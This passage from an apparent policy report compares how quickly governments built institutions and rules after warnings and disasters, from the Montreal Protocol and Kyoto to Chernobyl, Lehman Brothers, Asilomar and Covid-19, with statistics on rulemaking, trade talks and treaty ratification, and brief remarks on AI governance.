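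For a possible convention on AI, Villalobos and Maas suggest a hybrid that sets detailed duties where governments already agree and lists protocols to negotiate by set dates. The treaty on hazardous waste similarly set detailed rules for shipping waste and left liability for later. Deadlines can speed up drafting. The Berlin meeting gave the climate negotiators until 1997, and they met the deadline, but the text they produced had no chance of approval in the US Senate.

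### Why ozone was faster

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole, so scientific certainty does not explain the agreement. Some researchers still thought that winds or solar activity might be the cause. Governments did have a large international review from 1986, which concluded that continued growth in CFCs would lead to big ozone losses. A panel set up by the US space agency did not name CFCs as the main cause of the hole until 1988. Better evidence did not bring agreement on climate any faster. In its 1997 resolution, the US Senate objected to the cost and to the exemption for developing countries, not to weak science.

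The industries behind the two problems differed much more. A small number of chemical companies made CFCs, and in the mid-1970s the United States alone used nearly half of the world's supply. Greenhouse gases come from power stations, vehicles, farms and factories everywhere. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer's reply to Sunstein, argues that Sunstein underestimates this difference. Many more activities cause climate change, so governments need a much wider range of measures to deal with it.

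CFC makers could also switch to selling substitutes. By 1986 DuPont was making progress on them and supported an international freeze. Sunstein admits that the company's motives remain unclear. It may have cared about its reputation, CFCs were not very profitable, and American companies may have expected to beat foreign ones in the market for replacements. The earlier aerosol ban probably helped, because it gave American companies a reason to look for substitutes and left them with less to lose from a treaty. Acting early was therefore probably part of the reason the remedy was cheap. Nobody had a similarly cheap replacement for coal and oil in 1997. Wind and solar power have since become much cheaper, yet emissions are still rising, so affordable substitutes don't bring quick reductions when the whole energy system has to change.

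Trade rules played a smaller part in the first agreement. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and Kyoto had nothing comparable. DuPont had warned that without broad participation, production would move to countries that had not signed. Trade restrictions therefore help explain why nearly every country eventually joined, but they cannot explain why many governments cut CFCs before the protocol took effect, and by more than it required.

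### Sunstein's comparison

Sunstein thinks the balance of costs and benefits, especially for the United States, explains most of the difference. The figures below are in billions of 1985 dollars for Montreal and 1990 dollars for Kyoto.

| For the United States | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying | 21 | 325 |
| Benefit under the treaty | 3,575 | 12 |
| Benefit if it acted alone | 1,373 | 0 |
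| Net gain under the treaty | 3,554 | −313 |

By these estimates, each dollar the United States spent under Montreal would return about $170 in benefits, and each dollar spent under Kyoto about four cents. The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so it had no reason to cheat. A treaty still helped, because worldwide cuts would nearly triple the American benefit. Under Kyoto, the United States stood to lose even if every country complied, so it had no economic reason to take part.

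The two columns come from different kinds of analysis. The Montreal figures come from the EPA and rest largely on its estimate that, without controls, skin cancer would kill more than five million people by 2165. The Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. Their cost estimates ranged from $91 billion, if all countries could trade emission permits, to $852 billion with no effective trading. Even the lowest estimate is more than seven times the estimated benefit.

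The benefits are more doubtful than the costs. The Montreal analysis used a fairly low discount rate, and Sunstein concedes that a lower rate would greatly increase the benefits of climate action. Preventing $100 of damage a century from now is worth about $14 today at a 2% rate and less than $1 at 5%. Kyoto's benefits were also small because the treaty was limited. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, so the figures are little help in judging what deeper cuts by more countries would have been worth. In their reply, Orszag and Dinan (2008), two officials at the Congressional Budget Office, raise a more lasting difficulty. Better design could lower the total cost of cutting emissions, but it would do much less to change which countries benefit.

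Sunstein's argument depends on whether officials roughly believed the numbers, not on whether the numbers were right. For ozone, there is direct evidence that they did. In 1987 the Reagan administration was split until a study by the president's economic advisers found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than controlling CFCs would cost. One senior participant called the study a major break. But the Senate had already voted 80–2 for deep cuts, so the study probably mattered more in the White House than in Congress.

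The same reasoning helps explain why Europe resisted limits on CFCs and then championed limits on greenhouse gases. Several of its Kyoto targets were easier to meet than they looked. Germany's emissions in 1997 were already 10% below their 1990 level, largely because East German industry had collapsed, and Britain's were 5% below. Russia had promised only to stay at its 1990 level and was 30% under it, so it could expect to profit from selling its spare permits.

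### How much did understanding matter?

Before 1974, the delay in protecting the ozone layer was due entirely to ignorance. Companies sold CFCs for more than forty years without anyone suspecting that they could damage the stratosphere, and no government could have regulated a danger that nobody had imagined. After the first warning, companies and European governments used the remaining doubts as a reason to wait. The discovery of the ozone hole weakened that argument, but certainty wasn't necessary for action, since governments agreed on the treaty before scientists had explained the hole.

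By the 1990s, lack of understanding was a minor obstacle to action on climate. Governments had the IPCC's reports, had accepted the problem in a treaty and were meeting every year, but they disagreed about who should pay.

Knowledge of the remedy does seem to have mattered. By 1987 governments and companies had good reason to think they could replace CFCs cheaply, and this may have done more to bring about agreement on ozone than the last details of the chemistry. The four-stage argument starts with understanding the risk and leaves out understanding the remedy.

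Sunstein warns against drawing general conclusions from two cases, and the warning also applies to the rival explanations. Ozone had few producers, promising substitutes, trade restrictions and low costs, while Kyoto had none of these. The first two conditions also lower the cost of a treaty, so a cost-benefit explanation already partly includes them. Comparing the two cases also cannot show whether framework conventions save time, because governments used one in both. Separating the causes would require cases with some of these conditions but not others, such as a pollutant with only a few producers but no cheap substitute.

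## Institutions built quickly after disasters and warnings

The first limits under the ozone treaty, one of the quicker environmental agreements, came 15 years after the first warning. But governments adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, and they set up a global financial watchdog less than seven months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. These faster cases are evidence against the idea that governance follows a fixed, slow sequence of stages, though the evidence is weaker because in most of them the work began years before the disaster.

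### The Titanic and the radio laws

The Titanic sank on 15 April 1912, killing more than 1,500 people. A US law of 23 July required passenger ships to carry at least two radio operators and a backup power supply. The Radio Act of 13 August then required commercial and amateur stations to have licences, partly to stop their transmissions from drowning out distress calls.

*August 1912*, a history page from the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, a US government laboratory, credits the sinking of the Titanic with prompting the Radio Act. Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963) disputes this, because a Senate subcommittee had already heard all sides and finished its work on the bill before the ship sank. In Howeth's account, the disaster only ensured that the bill passed.

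The struggle over radio had lasted for years. American delegates helped write an international radio convention in Berlin in 1906, but radio companies persuaded the Senate not to ratify it. In January 1909 the liner Republic collided with another ship in fog off Nantucket. The Republic's radio operator called for help, and rescuers took about 1,650 people off the two ships. Only six people were reported dead. Within two weeks members of Congress had introduced three bills to make ships carry radio, but the session ended in March before any of them passed.

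A law of June 1910 required ocean-going ships with 50 or more passengers to have a radio and one skilled operator. Howeth thinks this weak law reassured the public and so reduced the pressure on Congress to do more. With only one operator, a ship's radio could go unattended while he slept. When the steamer Prinz Joachim hit a reef in the Bahamas before dawn in November 1911, six shore stations answered its calls, but no ships did. The politician William Jennings Bryan was aboard, and he then pressed Congress to strengthen the law. Congress was still studying the change when the Titanic sank. The operator of a ship no more than 20 miles away had gone off duty that night after working for 16 hours.

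According to United States Early Radio History, the Senate gave way and ratified the Berlin convention on 3 April 1912, twelve days before the sinking, after the other members had withdrawn America's invitation to the next radio conference. The Radio Act came four months after the sinking, but six years after governments had agreed on how to run ship radio.

The international response was slower. The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)* describes how delegates from 13 countries met in London in late 1913 and signed a convention on 20 January 1914, 21 months after the sinking. It required lifeboat places for everyone on board, continuous radio watches on the larger ships and an ice patrol in the Atlantic. Then the First World War began. Only five countries ratified the convention, including Britain, which reserved the right to delay enforcing parts of it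 until the war ended.

The 1914 convention never entered into force, but IMO's *History of life-saving appliances requirements* notes that the convention's basic fire rules reappeared in a new version in 1929. That version took effect in 1933, more than twenty years after the Titanic sank. American ships still began the ice patrol in 1914, because one government could run it without waiting for others.

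### Two speeds after Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not promptly tell its neighbours. On 21 May the IAEA's board called for two treaties, one requiring countries to report accidents that could spread radiation across borders and the other on helping each other after accidents. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 countries began drafting in Vienna on 21 July and had agreed on both texts by 15 August. The agency's member states adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

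The drafters had earlier agreements and guidelines to draw on. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* traces the history to a 1963 agreement among Nordic countries and to model agreements that the agency circulated in 1967. IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984) records that the board asked for a new expert group in February 1982. The agency issued guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. According to IAEA Bulletin (1986), the board told the drafters to take both sets into account.

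Much of the design stage was finished before most governments were ready to commit. The voluntary guidelines had not made Moscow report the accident. When asked what difference a treaty would have made in April, Hans Blix, the agency's head, told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation."

The legal terms also saved time. The notification treaty took effect 30 days after three states had agreed to be bound, and a state could agree simply by signing, without a vote in parliament, if its own law allowed that. The treaty was in force by 27 October. The nuclear test ban must be ratified by 44 named states, and it is still not in force because some of them have not done so. A low threshold works when a treaty is useful with few members, as a promise to warn neighbours is.

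These treaties dealt only with what happens after an accident. GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the audit office of the US Congress, points out that they did not cover the safe running of reactors or the prevention of accidents. That took much longer. IAEA Bulletin (1998) lists the steps towards the Convention on Nuclear Safety:

- September 1991: the agency's members ask for an outline.
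- May 1992 to February 1994: a group of experts meets seven times.
- September 1994: governments sign the convention.
- October 1996: it enters into force.
- April 1999: its members hold their first meeting to review each other's reports.

Drafting began more than five years after the accident, and governments signed the convention eight years after it. The convention is also mild, since it sets no detailed safety standards and its members judge one another's reports on their own plants. Governments probably found it easier to promise to warn one another of accidents than to let foreigners comment on how they ran their reactors. The danger was equally clear in both cases, so the difference in speed owes more to what each treaty required governments to give up.

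Work remained after the quick treaties were adopted. The agency's emergency centre formally opened in 1989. Brazil received help under the assistance treaty in 1987, after a radiation accident in the city of Goiânia, but by 1998 no country had formally invoked the notification treaty. The notification treaty now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

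### A new board and a long phase-in

Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and banks across the world stopped lending to each other. On 2 April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed in a declaration in London to create the Financial Stability Board. The board watches for dangers to the financial system and coordinates national regulators, but it has no power to bind anyone. It replaced the Financial Stability Forum, which had existed since 1999, and took over its staff and working methods while adding members and a stronger mandate.

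New rules for banks came from another existing body, the Basel Committee, where central bankers and supervisors have met since the 1970s. In December 2010 it published Basel III, standards that require banks to fund themselves with more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and to keep more cash readily available. The committee gave banks from 2013 to 2019 to comply. In 2017 it agreed on a further package, which it later delayed by a year because of Covid-19, and the last transition is due to end in January 2028. Each country must also write the standards into its own rules, and several have missed the committee's dates.

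The founding took under seven months, and the full rules will have taken more than nineteen years. Some of that delay was deliberate, because if every bank had raised capital at once in a recession, many would have cut lending and made the recession worse. A long phase-in is tolerable when the next crisis is likely to be years away, but nobody could know that in 2010.

### Rules before any accident

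Biologists have also acted on a warning before any disaster occurred. In 1973 researchers in California put genes from one organism into bacteria that could copy them, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some colleagues worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, and researchers largely complied.

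About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. They matched precautions to the estimated danger of each kind of experiment. Experiments that seemed harmless needed only ordinary care, riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and a few remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines based on this approach on 23 June 1976.

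By the dating rules used for the other cases, a working set of rules was in place about three years after the first demonstration and 23 months after the letter, though no accident had forced anyone to act.

The field's small size and public funding made this possible. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of the people who ran them knew each other. Most laboratories depended on public grants, so the National Institutes of Health could make the guidelines a condition of funding without a new law. The agency also already existed and had staff who could judge proposals, which removed most of the creation stage. Companies had barely entered the field, so nobody had factories or products to defend.

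The guidelines were a condition of grants, so they did not bind private companies, which mostly chose to follow them anyway. In the late 1970s Congress debated bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none. The agency began loosening its rules in 1978, as experiments continued without harm. This is close to the approach Collingridge recommended, because a grant condition is easy to correct. It is hard to judge how well the guidelines worked, because the danger may have been small all along.

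Vermeer suggests that the approach used for genetic engineering might suit AI that is widely accessible but could do great harm. However, public funders lack the hold over AI developers that they had over biologists. Chatham House compares the £100 million over two years that Britain gave its AI Safety Institute in 2023 with an estimated $527 billion of capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026.

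### Covid-19 and the missing annex

Covid-19 was a far larger disaster than any of these, but the response was much slower. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared it an international emergency in January 2020. Governments did not agree to negotiate a pandemic treaty until December 2021, and they adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. By then the official death count had passed seven million, and estimates of the true toll ranged from 19 million to 36 million.

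The agreement could not be opened for signature when it was adopted, because governments had left the hardest part to an annex that their assembly must adopt first. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and participating drug makers would set aside part of their vaccines, tests and treatments for WHO to distribute. The assembly asked for a draft in time for its meeting in May 2026. Even on that schedule, the first signature would come more than six years after the emergency began, and the agreement would then need 60 ratifications to take effect.

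Everyone in the talks on a WHO pandemic agreement understood that pathogens cross borders, but they disagreed over what poorer countries should get in return for samples and over who would pay. The United States stopped taking part in January 2025. Governments had more success amending WHO's existing health regulations. They adopted the amendments in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for every member that had not formally opted out.

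| Trigger | Early result | Time taken | Later result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic, April 1912 | US law on radio operators, July 1912 | 3 months | Safety-at-sea treaty in force, 1933 | Over 20 years |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Accident treaties adopted, September 1986 | 5 months | Convention on Nuclear Safety in force, October 1996 | 10 years 6 months |
| Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Financial Stability Board, April 2009 | Under 7 months | Last Basel III transition due to end, January 2028 | Over 19 years |
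| Berg's letter, July 1974 | US guidelines, June 1976 | 23 months | None needed so far | |
| Covid-19 emergency, January 2020 | Health regulations amended, June 2024 | 4 years 4 months | Pandemic Agreement adopted, May 2025 | Over 5 years |

### When does a crisis produce reform?

Chatham House tried to explain such differences by comparing the financial crisis, Covid-19 and WannaCry, a cyberattack in May 2017. WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in a day and demanded a ransom. In Britain it shut down hospital equipment and cost the health service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A lone researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address.

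After the attack, Britain reorganised its handling of cyber emergencies, with its new National Cyber Security Centre in the lead. Little changed internationally, which the researchers attribute to the lack of any body with the authority to act. They credit the attack with helping states agree that hospitals are off limits, but the UN norms they cite date from 2015, before the attack, so here too the crisis mostly drew attention to existing work.

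From the three cases, Chatham House concludes that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting reform when:

- the problem is clear and nobody can deny it
- it hurts all the major powers about equally, so that none can blame a rival or hope to gain
- it falls in a field where people already trust the experts
- international bodies or procedures for that field already exist.

The financial crisis met all of these conditions. Covid-19 had the scale, but governments argued about where the virus came from, many people distrusted the experts, and the WHO could not make anyone comply. The study's main finding about institutions is that crises speed up existing mechanisms but "rarely create them from scratch". The speed of the response to the financial crisis also left poorer countries with little say in the rules that followed.

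The finding about existing bodies also fits cases outside the study well. Congress already had the radio bills in 1912, the IAEA already had its guidelines in 1986, and the biologists already had a funding agency. The condition about equal harm fits less well. Chernobyl was clearly one country's fault, it happened during the Cold War, and neighbouring countries were furious, yet the Soviet Union sent experts to help write both treaties. Perhaps blame matters less when the remedy places little burden on the country at fault.

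### Does major change require a crisis?

Chesterman argues that major change in the global order requires a crisis, citing the creation of the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second. Chesterman also traces the IAEA to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo on chemical weapons to the trenches of the First World War.

The two world organisations are good evidence. Governments built both within a couple of years of the fighting, and they were new bodies, which makes them exceptions to the Chatham House finding. But besides shocking people, a world war leaves a few victors able to set terms for everyone else, as in Young's imposed orders, which a financial crash or a pandemic does not do.

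The other examples fit the pattern less well. The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima, and if a gap that long counts, almost any institution can be said to have followed some crisis. Governments signed a declaration against poison gas shells in 1899, before the First World War, in which they used gas on a huge scale.

Governments have also created institutions without a disaster to prompt them. They founded the international postal union in 1874 because sending letters abroad was expensive and confusing. Twenty-seven countries attended the Berlin radio conference of 1906, six years before the Titanic sank. Chesterman could reasonably answer that post and radio are technical matters and not part of the global order, but this would narrow the claim to a handful of cases, and it is unclear whether a body to inspect AI laboratories would be one of them. A safer claim is that governments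 can set up useful coordination without a shock, but seldom accept a serious limit on their own power without one.

Both arguments are also subject to selection bias, because people seldom write histories of crises that changed nothing. Chatham House partly avoids this by including Covid-19 as a failure, but three cases are too few to separate the effects of four conditions.

Studying only the disasters that led to new institutions can make a factor seem to matter when it doesn't. Suppose that 10 of 100 disasters lead to a new institution within a year, and that 8 of those 10 happen in fields with an existing international body. Of the other 90 disasters, 72 also happen in such fields. Reform then follows 8 of the 80 disasters in fields with an existing body and 2 of the 20 elsewhere, which is 10% in both cases. A researcher who looked only at the 10 successes could wrongly conclude that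 existing bodies make reform likely.

Governments failed to agree on treaties for chemical accidents as quickly as they did for nuclear ones after Chernobyl. In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people within days, far more than Chernobyl killed immediately. Watanabe reports that by 1987 the UN's environment programme was proposing treaties on chemical accidents modelled on the nuclear ones. The closest worldwide equivalent, a labour convention on preventing major industrial accidents, came in 1993, and few countries have ratified it.

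A fairer test is to look at every large accident in one field, regardless of what followed. Four reactor accidents stand out: Windscale in England in 1957, Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. The IAEA existed at the time of all four, though it was only months old in 1957. Only Chernobyl led to new worldwide treaties within a year. The voluntary guidelines of the mid-1980s came several years after Three Mile Island. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed strengthening the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but in 2015 the convention's members adopted only a non-binding declaration.

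An existing agency was therefore not enough. Chernobyl spread more fallout to other countries than the other accidents did, and those countries' governments waited longer to hear about it. Four accidents are too few to prove that the fallout and the delay led to the treaties of 1986, but that explanation would also account for why the treaties covered warnings and assistance and not the reactors themselves.

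## What statistics show about the time rules and treaties take

Well-known cases such as nuclear weapons, ozone and climate may not be typical, since people study them because they were important. Researchers have also timed larger sets of rules and treaties, ranging from dozens to thousands, but each set covers only part of the path from a warning to a working institution. American agencies take one to eight years on average to write an important rule, depending on the agency. Governments that conclude a trade agreement typically negotiate for about two years, and a signed treaty often doesn't take legal effect for two years or more.

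### From warning to control

Some of the longest delays involve substances that harm people slowly. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that asbestos dust injured people who breathed it and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. In 1998 the British government decided to ban white asbestos, and the European Union followed a year later.

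The European Environment Agency collected 14 histories of this kind, including those of the solvent benzene and of PCBs, oily liquids that manufacturers used in electrical equipment. In 1897 a Swedish doctor described fatal blood disease in tyre workers exposed to benzene, and in 1937 Harvard researchers reported that PCBs could damage the liver.

| Hazard | Early warning | Control | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
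| Asbestos | 1898 | British decision to ban white asbestos, 1998 | 100 |
| Benzene | 1897 | Strict US workplace limit, 1987 | 90 |
| PCBs | 1937 | US law against making them, 1976 | 39 |
| CFCs | 1974 | First limits under the Montreal Protocol, 1989 | 15 |

These figures depend heavily on what counts as control. Britain first regulated dust in asbestos factories in 1931, and counting that as control would cut the asbestos lag from 100 years to 33. American employers also faced weaker limits on benzene before 1987.

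The 14 histories also do not show how long the delay usually is. According to the study's second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the first volume looked at selected hazards and asked whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm. A hazard that regulators dealt with promptly would have been a poor choice for such a book. The histories omit warnings that turned out to be false, so they cannot show how often it was right to wait.

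A warning alone may achieve little because the people who would pay for prevention have a reason to resist it, even when everybody accepts the evidence. The European Environment Agency points out that the costs of prevention are usually visible and soon, and it is clear who must pay them, while the costs of doing nothing come later and are harder to assign to anyone.

### Rules from agencies that already exist

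GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) timed all 58 significant standards issued between 1981 and 2010 by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces. It measured the time from when OSHA publicly announced work on a standard to when the final text appeared. The standards took an average of seven years and nine months, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. By GAO's dates, ten took less than three years and 16 took more than ten years.

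The slowest standard covered scaffolds on building sites, which are not a new technology. Much of the delay comes from the work OSHA must do before it can regulate. It must show that employers in each affected industry can meet a standard and can afford to. Its staff visit workplaces to find out, usually only with the employer's permission. If they want to survey an industry, designing the survey and getting it approved takes at least a year. Courts then review OSHA's standards more strictly than they review most agencies' rules.

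Officials and experts told GAO that Congress and successive presidents had added many of these steps since 1980. In its early days, OSHA took only six months to two years to issue major rules, including disputed ones on asbestos and vinyl chloride, according to testimony before the Senate HELP Committee.

OSHA spends much of its rulemaking time gathering information, mostly about the remedy and its cost. Politics adds to the delay. OSHA spent more than eight years on a rule about physical strain at work, and Congress struck it down after the final text was published.

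Deadlines may speed up rulemaking. Congress or the courts set a timetable for nine of the 58 OSHA standards, and those took 55 months on average, which implies an average of about 100 months for the other 49. But Congress excused OSHA from some of the usual steps for at least three of the nine. Legislators may also set deadlines mainly for rules that are urgent or already well prepared, in which case the deadline itself explains less of the difference.

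GAO's list understates how long the benzene standard took. It gives 4.2 years because it counts from 1983, after courts had ruled against OSHA's first attempts. Standards finished in the 1980s took 70 months on average and those finished in the 1990s took 118, but at least part of that increase reflects the agency's age. OSHA opened in 1971, so no standard it finished in 1983 could have taken more than 12 years.

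OSHA is slower than most American regulators. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) timed 16 rules, drawn at random from four agencies, and found an average of just over four years:

| Agency | What it regulates | Average for four rules |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Financial markets | Just over 1 year |
| Department of Transportation | Cars, aircraft and spaceflight | Just over 3 years |
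| Environmental Protection Agency | Air and water | 5½ years |
| Food and Drug Administration | Food and medicines | 7 years |

Two rules on food and medicines took more than ten years each, which raised the average. The median, or middle value, was about three years and five months. GAO studied sixteen rules, which cannot represent the whole government. The agencies could only estimate when they had started work on each rule, and their staff had sometimes worked on a problem for years before the official start. GAO found that a rule's economic importance did not explain most of the differences in how long the rules took.

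Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a study by the consumer group Public Citizen, which found that rules with large economic effects took about two and a half years on average from their first appearance on the government's agenda, or almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency. When an agency asked for public views before drafting a rule, the average rose above four years. Legal Planet notes that these figures can't show whether the extra round slows agencies down or whether agencies add it when a rule is already difficult.

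Agencies can also skip the proposal stage. GAO separately examined a random sample of 1,338 final rules from 2003 to 2010 and found that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules and 44% of the rest without first publishing a proposal, most often by claiming "good cause". OSHA has its own power to issue emergency rules but did not use it between 1983 and GAO's 2012 report, because it found the necessary evidence too hard to assemble.

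Voluntary standards avoid most of these legal hurdles, yet they can take just as long. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites Chris Meserole, who heads an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. He complained that an international standard on managing AI risks had taken four to five years, which was far too long. ISO and IEC published the standard in 2023, so its drafters did most of their work before ChatGPT existed. This is only one example, but it shows that soft law is not always quick. A company can write its own code of conduct in weeks, while an ISO standard takes longer because national standards bodies have to agree on it.

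### How long trade talks last

Governments negotiate so many trade agreements that researchers can compare them statistically. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, timed 88 regional agreements from 1988 to 2009. The average time from the announcement of talks to the announcement of a deal was 28 months.

They then estimated what affects the rate at which unfinished talks end in a deal. In their model this rate is

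*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …)

where *h*₀(*t*) is the basic rate after *t* days of talks, each *x* is a feature of the negotiation, and each β measures how strongly that feature matters. A negative β means slower talks. For the logarithm of the number of parties, β is −0.642, so doubling the number of parties multiplies the rate by 2 to the power −0.642, or about 0.64. For talks between countries in different regions β is −0.687, which halves the rate. Four countries in different regions would therefore finish at about a third of the rate of two neighbours.

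Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner. Neither population nor the amount the partners already sold to each other made a detectable difference.

In a larger sample of 198 trade agreements since 1990, the median time from the start of talks to signature was about 21 months, and the average was two and a half years. The shortest talks, between India and Sri Lanka, lasted 26 days, and the longest lasted almost 14 years. Talks took longer when the partners' earlier agreements were less alike. Among democracies, they also took longer when a deal went further beyond what each side had accepted before. If an extra tenth of the possible provisions were new to the partners, these talks lasted about nine months longer. Less democratic countries showed no such effect, perhaps because their leaders worry less about voters. Deals that allowed members to suspend some duties in an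 emergency took less time to negotiate, which fits the bargaining theory that states hold out longer when more is at stake.

Global trade talks have been much slower. Moser and Rose list the rounds held under the world trade system since 1947:

| Round | Began | Participants | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 1947 | 23 | 6 |
| Annecy | 1949 | 13 | 4 |
| Torquay | 1950 | 38 | 7 |
| Geneva II | 1955 | 26 | 16 |
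| Dillon | 1960 | 26 | 22 |
| Kennedy | 1964 | 62 | 37 |
| Tokyo | 1973 | 102 | 74 |
| Uruguay | 1986 | 123 | 91 |
| Doha | 2001 | 153 | More than 123, unfinished in 2012 |

The growing number of participants probably explains part of the increase in the length of trade rounds, but the second Geneva round took more than twice as long as Torquay with a dozen fewer participants. The agenda also grew, as early rounds mostly cut tariffs and later ones also covered subsidies, services and patents. Nine rounds are too few to separate the effect of more participants from that of a larger agenda.

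The regional samples also include only talks that ended in a deal, leaving out those that governments abandoned or had not finished when the researchers stopped counting. The figure of 28 months is therefore the average for successful talks. It is too optimistic an estimate for talks that are just starting, which may take longer or fail.

### Counting the unfinished cases

Statisticians call a case censored when it is still unfinished at the end of a study, so its full length is unknown. Suppose ten groups of countries begin talks at the same time. Six finish, after 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 years, and the other four are still talking after 12. The finished talks average three years, but including the 12 years that each unfinished one has already lasted raises the average over all ten to at least (18 + 48)/10, or 6.6 years. That average will rise as the four continue, and they may never finish.

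The median is a better measure when some talks are unfinished. When the ten talks are ranked from shortest to longest, the fifth and sixth took four and five years, so the median is four and a half years however long the last four continue. This works only when more than half of the cases have finished.

Survival analysis, the method Moser and Rose use, can account for unfinished cases by estimating a rate. In the example, the ten talks have run for 66 years in total and six have ended, which is about one ending for every 11 years of talks. If the chance of finishing were the same every year, the expected length would be about 11 years. But no talks finished after the fifth year, so a constant rate is probably wrong. The talks look more like two groups, one that settles fairly soon and another that may never settle.

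The global trade rounds show the same effect. The eight finished rounds averaged 32 months. Counting the unfinished Doha round at its length as of 2012 raises the average to at least 42 months.

Leaving out unfinished cases distorts OSHA's average less. In 2012 the agency had been working on a silica standard since 1997, a beryllium standard since 2000 and a standard on walking surfaces since 2003. Including the time already spent on these three would raise the average for all standards only from 7.75 years to about 8. OSHA issued the silica standard in 2016, after about 19 years, roughly as long as the slowest of the 58 finished standards took. The distortion is greatest when many cases are unfinished, as with treaties.

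### From signature to legal force

In *Delayed Ratification*, Haftel and Thompson (2011) studied 2,595 bilateral investment treaties from 1959 to 2007. In these treaties, two countries promise to protect each other's investors. Because the treaties have very similar terms, differences in how quickly they were ratified are more likely to come from the countries than from the text.

About half of investment treaties took effect within two years of signature, some in the same month. More than a fifth were still not in force in 2007. Around 60% of those had been waiting for more than five years, including a treaty between France and Chad signed in 1960. Of the treaties that did take effect, more than 90% did so within five years, so a researcher who left out the others would underestimate the delay. Some 600 were still unratified when Haftel and Thompson summarized their work for policymakers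 in *The Politics of Investment Treaty Ratification*.

The need for parliamentary approval explains much of the delay. The model predicts that almost all treaties would be in force within five years if neither country needed its legislature's approval, but only about half would be if at least one needed majorities in two chambers. Other checks on the leader's power also slowed ratification, in line with the theory of veto players. Allies and countries that voted alike at the UN ratified faster. So did larger economies, perhaps because they have more staff to find out in advance what a partner's parliament will accept.

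Countries with a shared colonial history took longer to ratify their treaties, although one might expect them to understand each other better. Haftel and Thompson suggest that such countries may sign treaties mainly as a gesture of friendship and then feel little pressure to ratify them.

Governments often fail to foresee opposition to ratifying the treaties they sign. The United States and Russia signed an investment treaty in 1992. The US Senate soon approved it, but rival business interests fought over it in Russia's parliament, and the oil lobby was especially hostile. Almost twenty years later, Russia had still not ratified it. The benefits and drawbacks of such treaties were already known, so better research would have done little to speed up ratification.

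In *Ratification of the 1992 Climate Change Convention*, Fredriksson and Gaston (2000) examined how long countries took to ratify the UN's multilateral framework treaty on climate. Countries with high carbon dioxide emissions were more likely to ratify early, as were those with stronger civil liberties. Fredriksson and Gaston think the high emitters were under great political pressure to join, even though they had the most to fear from climate policy. It probably also helped that the convention, unlike the Kyoto Protocol, set no numerical limits.

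Knowledge Ecology International, or KEI, a group that campaigns on patents and copyright, compared how long 50 agreements took to enter into force:

| | Intellectual property | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements listed | 29 | 21 |
| Median ratifications required | 5 | 20 |
| Median years to entry into force | 3.56 | 1.86 |
| Average years to entry into force | 4.13 | 3.42 |

The second group is a mix of treaties on human rights, tobacco, landmines and outer space. These treaties usually needed four times as many ratifications as those in the first group but took effect in about half the time. A low threshold helped the accident treaties after Chernobyl take effect quickly, but in this comparison governments' willingness to ratify seems to have mattered more. An agreement on classifying the images in trademarks needed only five ratifications but took 12 years to get them.

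Medians are safer than averages because a single error usually changes them less. For example, the table dates the landmine treaty's entry into force to 2009 instead of 1999. Correcting this lowers the second group's average from 3.42 years to 2.89, but its median only from 1.86 to 1.81.

Censoring also affects the table, because three of the intellectual-property agreements were not yet in force when KEI compiled it and so do not count towards the median. One of them, on performers' rights in film and television, took effect in 2020, almost eight years after governments adopted it. The other two, on computer chip designs and counterfeit goods, have never taken effect. Counting all three as slow cases raises the median from 3.56 years to about 4.2.

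### Laws on the books that change little

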